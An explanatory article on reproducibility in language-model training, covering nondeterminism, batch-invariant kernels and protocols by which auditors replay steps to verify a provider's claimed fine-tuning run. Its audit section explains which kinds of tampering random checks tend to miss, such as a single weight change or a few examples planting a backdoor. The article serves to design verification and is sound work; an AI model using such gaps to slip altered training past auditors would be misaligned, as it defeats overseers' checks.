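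Heavy-tailed gradients don't prevent bitwise replay, because a rerun with the same random draws produces the same extreme gradients. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model in *OPEN-1B*, the largest gradient norm was about 55 times the median, and two extreme batches each triggered a rule that made the optimizer skip five updates. Anyone can still replay any step of the model's pretraining bit for bit.

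Heavy-tailed gradient noise matters more when someone tries to replicate the outcomes, because if rare gradients ruin only an occasional run, a replication with a few seeds will probably miss the problem. Refusal rates can still be averaged across runs, since a refusal rate lies between 0 and 100% and its standard deviation can't exceed 50 points.

Heavy-tailed gradient noise can make a conclusion depend on a setting that looks unimportant, such as the clipping threshold. If the rare large gradients mostly point the same way, the threshold changes the average update, so a finding at a threshold of 1 might not hold at 10. A single bad run could also reverse a comparison of two recipes that uses few seeds.

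### Why the same seed can give different numbers

A seed fixes the random choices in a run, but not the order in which the computer adds numbers, and that order affects the rounding.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the results of text generation vary because the batch of requests processed together varies. Users can't control which other requests share their batch. Many engineers instead blame the unpredictable order in which thousands of parallel GPU cores finish, but the usual software adds numbers in the same order every time when given exactly the same batch.

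Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The order in which cores finish can also affect the gradients during training, because the attention calculation that produces them often lets each core add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Developers can force a fixed order, but *DASH* (2026) reports that this can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times as fast.

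A run that repeats exactly on one machine may give different results on another. As *OPEN-1B* explains, a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different random sequences from the same seed. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, and others round twice. Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, whereas NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. The data order can also change if the developer uses a different number of GPUs.

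The OPEN-1B developers chose one convention for each of these operations and applied it on every machine. For example, they computed each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every chip produced the same result. This consistency made training roughly five to seven times slower than with standard optimized software.

### Batch-invariant computation

Batch-invariant software adds the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Attention, for example, sums contributions from all the earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split the sum into four blocks of 250 when the GPU has spare capacity and two blocks of 500 when it is busy. A batch-invariant version always uses blocks of a fixed size, such as 256 tokens, which gives three full blocks and one of 232.

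With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The slowdown was moderate even in an early version. For an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improvements to the attention code. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a widely used text-generation program, later reduced the slowdown to about 34% and extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

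The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with eleven simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. Switching the whole batch to batch-invariant code cut throughput by 56%. In *CoRun* (2026), the batch-invariant version of one matrix multiplication was 36 times slower than the standard version. CoRun instead pads batches to a fixed size, so the standard code always splits its sums the same way.

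*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a solution with less overhead. A GPU runs a small program called a kernel for each operation, and many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results still vary because the software chooses a different kernel, or different settings for the same kernel, when the batch changes. Detent fixes only the few values that make this choice depend on the batch, and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic.

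This method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per generated token as the standard software. The built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for pretraining, post-training and text generation, and reports their overhead as minimal.

Detent makes runs repeatable and can also remove the training-inference mismatch, as VeXact did in the experiments on collapse. Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO in bfloat16. With the standard software, the reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 between steps 299 and 500. With Detent, it reached 0.84, and training took 1.18 times as long per token. The guarantee holds only while the model, hardware, software and fixed values stay the same, so an auditor with a different type of GPU could get different numbers.

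### How an auditor checks a claimed run

A company that pays a provider to fine-tune a model may want to know whether the provider followed the agreed recipe. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the repetition but are far too slow for large models. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier on 16 inputs.

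A cheaper audit repeats only part of the run. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the underlying data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, use this procedure:

1. Before training, the client and provider agree on the starting model, data and settings, and record their hashes.
2. During training, the provider hashes a record of every step and regularly saves a full checkpoint.
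3. After training, the provider seals the records by handing over a hash that covers all of them.
4. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random.
5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results with the sealed records.

The provider has to seal the records before learning which steps the auditor will check. Otherwise it could run those steps properly and make up the records for the rest. Along with the model's weights, each checkpoint must contain Adam's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the position in the dataset and the state of the random-number generator, because the next step depends on all of them.

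If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of selecting at least one false step is 5% when there is one, 23% when there are five and 41% when there are ten. Replaying from a checkpoint raises these chances because the auditor also reruns the steps between the checkpoint and each target. In one test by Xia and colleagues, with checkpoints every five steps, the chance of covering at least one of five false steps rose to 55%.

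If the provider alters the weights at step 50 and then follows the recipe correctly, every later step agrees with the one before it, so only a replay that crosses step 50 will reveal the change. Random checks are therefore good at catching a provider that departs from the recipe throughout a run, but they can easily miss a single change. *OPEN-1B* points out that a few bad examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and proposes that many volunteers each check different steps until together they have covered the whole run.

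Xia and colleagues tried to make random checks more efficient by concentrating on steps with unusual loss changes or parameter updates. To have a 90% chance of selecting one of five steps with an altered learning rate, the auditor needed 19 checks instead of 74. For five skipped updates, the same method needed 92 checks in two of three runs.

Heavy-tailed noise could make it less useful for an auditor to target extreme updates. If an honest run has many of them, the auditor would use checks on them that could have gone to other steps. The auditor still has to repeat a step to find out whether its update is genuine, because an extreme update isn't evidence of cheating.

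### Exact matches and tolerances

When the auditor's numbers differ slightly from the provider's, the auditor has to decide whether rounding can explain the difference.

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences by having both sides calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. Small discrepancies usually disappear in the rounding, except when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

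For example, if the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "down", and the auditor also rounds down to 2. But copying every rounding direction would create new errors. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both would normally round to 3, but an instruction to round down would give the auditor 2. The trainer therefore records directions only for results far enough from any value the computer can store exactly.

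With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The auditor repeats the full run and compares hashes of the checkpoints. If the final results differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the two runs disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. To settle the dispute, a judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

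Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, accept small numerical differences instead. Their system, AFTUNE, divides training into blocks that each cover a few layers and a few steps. The auditor recomputes selected blocks and accepts the result if the relative error is below a threshold. The recomputation runs in a protected area of a processor at the provider's site, and the only output is whether the check passed. A client can therefore audit the fine-tuning of a proprietary model without seeing its weights.

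Xia and colleagues require the replay to match the original run exactly, which they achieve by using the same type of GPU, the same software and deterministic kernels. They replayed 2,100 steps without any differing bits, 1,800 of them on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 300 on a 14-billion-parameter model. In a separate 100-step trial, they planted a false record in which the provider reported an update of size zero at step 35. The auditor's replay gave 0.085, and the audit rejected the run. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training.

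| Method | Hardware | Result must match | Largest language model | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | different NVIDIA GPUs | exactly, using recorded rounding | 117 million parameters | 64-bit arithmetic and a rounding log |
| Jin and colleagues | can differ | within a tolerance | 14 billion | 11% to 28% more time for the 14-billion model |
| Xia and colleagues | same GPU type and software | exactly | 14 billion | 9% to 11% more time for the 7- and 8-billion models |
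| *OPEN-1B* | many types of chip | exactly | 1.6 billion | five to seven times slower |

The 9% to 11% figure is for sequences of 512 tokens. In a separate benchmark of a 7-billion-parameter model, the overhead of deterministic training with full record-keeping was 13% at that length and 50% at 2,048 tokens. The overhead could therefore be higher for preference data with long responses. Xia and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, but DPO should be no harder to replay, since its dataset and reference model are also fixed.

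Allowing a tolerance is more convenient than requiring an exact match because the auditor doesn't need identical hardware, but a loose tolerance weakens the check. If rounding error alone makes the recomputed result differ by about 0.001% and the auditor accepts differences of up to 1%, a deliberate change a thousand times larger than the rounding error could pass.

The tolerance should therefore be as tight as honest runs allow. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) set a separate tolerance for each operation in a model. For language models, the rounding errors they measured across four types of GPU were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the largest mathematically possible, which allowed a much stricter test. They tried this test on the outputs of finished models, where errors don't carry over from one training step to the next.

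### How small differences grow

A tolerance that works for one step may be far too tight for 300, because each step starts from the slightly different parameters left by the one before. Suppose the auditor's parameters begin with a relative difference of $10^{-7}$ from the provider's, about the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, and the difference grows by 5% at each step. After $n$ steps it is

$$e_n=10^{-7}\times1.05^{\,n}$$

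| Steps | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00000013 |
| 16 | 0.00000022 |
| 100 | 0.000013 |
| 200 | 0.0017 |
| 300 | 0.23 |

After 300 steps, the two models would differ by 23% even if both sides had followed the recipe. A tolerance wide enough to allow that would be useless for detecting changes to the recipe. The 5% growth per step is only an illustration, and new rounding errors at every step would make the difference larger.

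Auditors avoid this growth by checking short segments, each starting from a recorded checkpoint, so differences from earlier segments don't carry over. If the differences grow 5% per step, a tenfold increase in the tolerance would let the auditor replay only about 47 more steps before the differences in an honest run exceeded it.

Jin and colleagues measured this trade-off. The error in the recomputed parameters grew with the number of steps and layers in a block, but smaller blocks require the provider to store and hash data more often. For a 14-billion-parameter model, training was 28% slower with blocks of two layers and four steps, and 11% slower with blocks of four layers and sixteen steps. The larger blocks also reduced storage from 304 to 179 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples.

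Differences between runs can shrink as well as grow. In the two-basin example, a small difference near the dividing line grows by 4% per step. Close to either minimum, the difference between two runs with the same noise draws shrinks by about 8% per step, because the slope pulls them together. A rounding error could therefore disappear if both runs are in the same basin, but it could have a lasting effect if it puts them on opposite sides of the line.

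Extreme gradients can cause problems for tolerance-based checks, though they don't affect bitwise replay. The curvature of the minibatch loss multiplies an existing difference between runs, and an unusual minibatch may combine a large gradient with high curvature. Rules that respond to extreme gradients can also turn a tiny difference into a large one. OPEN-1B skips updates when the gradient norm exceeds 5, so if the original run calculated 5.0001 and the replay calculated 4.9999, only the original run would skip them. Exact arithmetic avoids this problem, and a tolerance-based audit could avoid it by recording each decision to skip.

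### Checking generated text in reinforcement learning

In a DPO audit, the provider can commit to every training example before the run begins. With PPO or GRPO, the policy generates the responses during training, so the auditor also has to check that they came from the policy. Otherwise a provider could insert responses of its own choosing and still calculate every later gradient correctly. The auditor would also need to recompute the rewards and know which version of the policy generated each response, especially in asynchronous training.

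Developers need a similar check on their own software. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, points out that a faster way of generating text can change the policy's probabilities, which would be another source of training-inference mismatch.

Generating the responses again is the simplest check, but it works only if the software is deterministic. Xin and colleagues generated 512 responses to math problems with fixed sampling seeds, then generated them again with different requests sharing the batches. All 512 were identical, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. SGLang's own deterministic mode also passed when every request used ordinary random sampling. But its responses changed if another request in the batch used a different sampling method, so an auditor would need to know about those requests too.

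Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check that allows for rounding differences. It uses a common sampling method in which the software adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\hat t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the random number. If the provider and auditor use the same seed, they get the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token.

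Suppose the temperature is 1, "yes" has a logit of 2.0 and a random number of 0.3, and "no" has 1.9 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the software should pick "no". If the provider's text has "yes" instead, the gap is only 0.1, and a slight difference in the logits could explain it. A gap of 5 would be much harder to explain. The auditor calculates the gap for every token and averages the gaps over many tokens.

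The auditor runs the model on the provider's finished text, so one differing token doesn't change the rest of the comparison. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With about 300 tokens, the method could reliably detect that a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. When they set one model's threshold using combined results from two types of GPU, the differences between honest runs were larger, and a small change in sampling temperature was harder to detect.

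An alternative is to record compressed fingerprints of the model's internal activations. These can reveal a substituted model after only a few tokens, but they don't prove that the model generated the text. Someone could write a response by hand, run the model on it and record valid activations. Verifying reinforcement learning would therefore require a check on the sampled tokens as well as a fingerprint.

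Averaging over tokens can also hide rare mismatches, which the experiments on collapse suggest may be what makes reinforcement learning unstable. Karvonen and colleagues reduce the influence of these mismatches further by capping very large gaps so that a few outliers don't dominate the average. An auditor who wants to find them should look at the largest gaps as well as the average. Karvonen and colleagues also describe versions of the score that give rare large gaps more weight.

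### Unreported runs and discarded seeds

Replaying a run shows that the recorded calculations produced the recorded results, not that the recipe reliably produces a safe model. Xia and colleagues note that a successful audit covers only the intervals it checks and establishes neither the quality of the final model nor how much computation the provider used. The provider could have followed the agreed recipe perfectly on harmful data. *OPEN-1B* can be replayed in full, but its released model comes from a single run with seed 42, so the replay doesn't show how a run with another seed would have turned out.

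An auditor also can't tell from a replay whether the developer tried other seeds and discarded the results. In the two-basin example, half the runs ended with a refusal rate of 95% and half with 85%. A developer who trains five models and releases the best has a 97% chance of releasing one that refuses at the 95% rate. An auditor could replay that run perfectly, yet anyone who used the same recipe with a new seed would have an even chance of getting a model with the 85% rate.

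Choosing the best run can be honest and may give users a safer model, but it is misleading to present that model's score as typical of the recipe. If the runs differed partly through luck on the safety test, the chosen model will also tend to score lower when retested. If the developer chose it for its mathematics score, its safety could be better or worse than average.

Developers can also discard parts of a run. K2-Horizon's developers restarted training dozens of times to get past one loss spike, and they reported the failed attempts. A record that contained only the successful segments would also pass a replay, but readers couldn't tell from it how fragile the run had been.

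Fixing the seeds in advance would make a claim about the recipe more credible. The developer would publish a hash of the complete recipe, the number of runs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, then let an outside source pick the seeds. Developers who picked their own could try many in private and register only those that had worked. The outside source could be a public randomness beacon, which publishes unpredictable numbers at regular times. Xia and colleagues propose using one to choose which steps to audit.

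The developer has to fix the recipe before learning the seeds, since even reordering the dataset can have the same effect as a new seed. The developer would then report every registered run, including any that collapsed, and the auditor would check some steps from each. This would prevent the developer from choosing a lucky seed for the final results, but it wouldn't reveal earlier experiments. A small number of runs would still be weak evidence, since five clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%.

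Some researchers already follow parts of this practice. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) used seeds 0, 1 and 2 for each training method, always evaluated the final checkpoint and reported every result. But its reinforcement-learning runs all started from the same supervised model, so the spread in their results doesn't include variation from supervised training.

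*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a small reinforcement-learning study, lists all eight of its seeds. After training, the experimenters rechecked the hashes and replayed the recorded interactions with the environment. They also disclosed two facts that replaying the runs could not have revealed: they had chosen the comparison for their main result after seeing the data, and their uncertainty intervals covered variation between test episodes but not between seeds.
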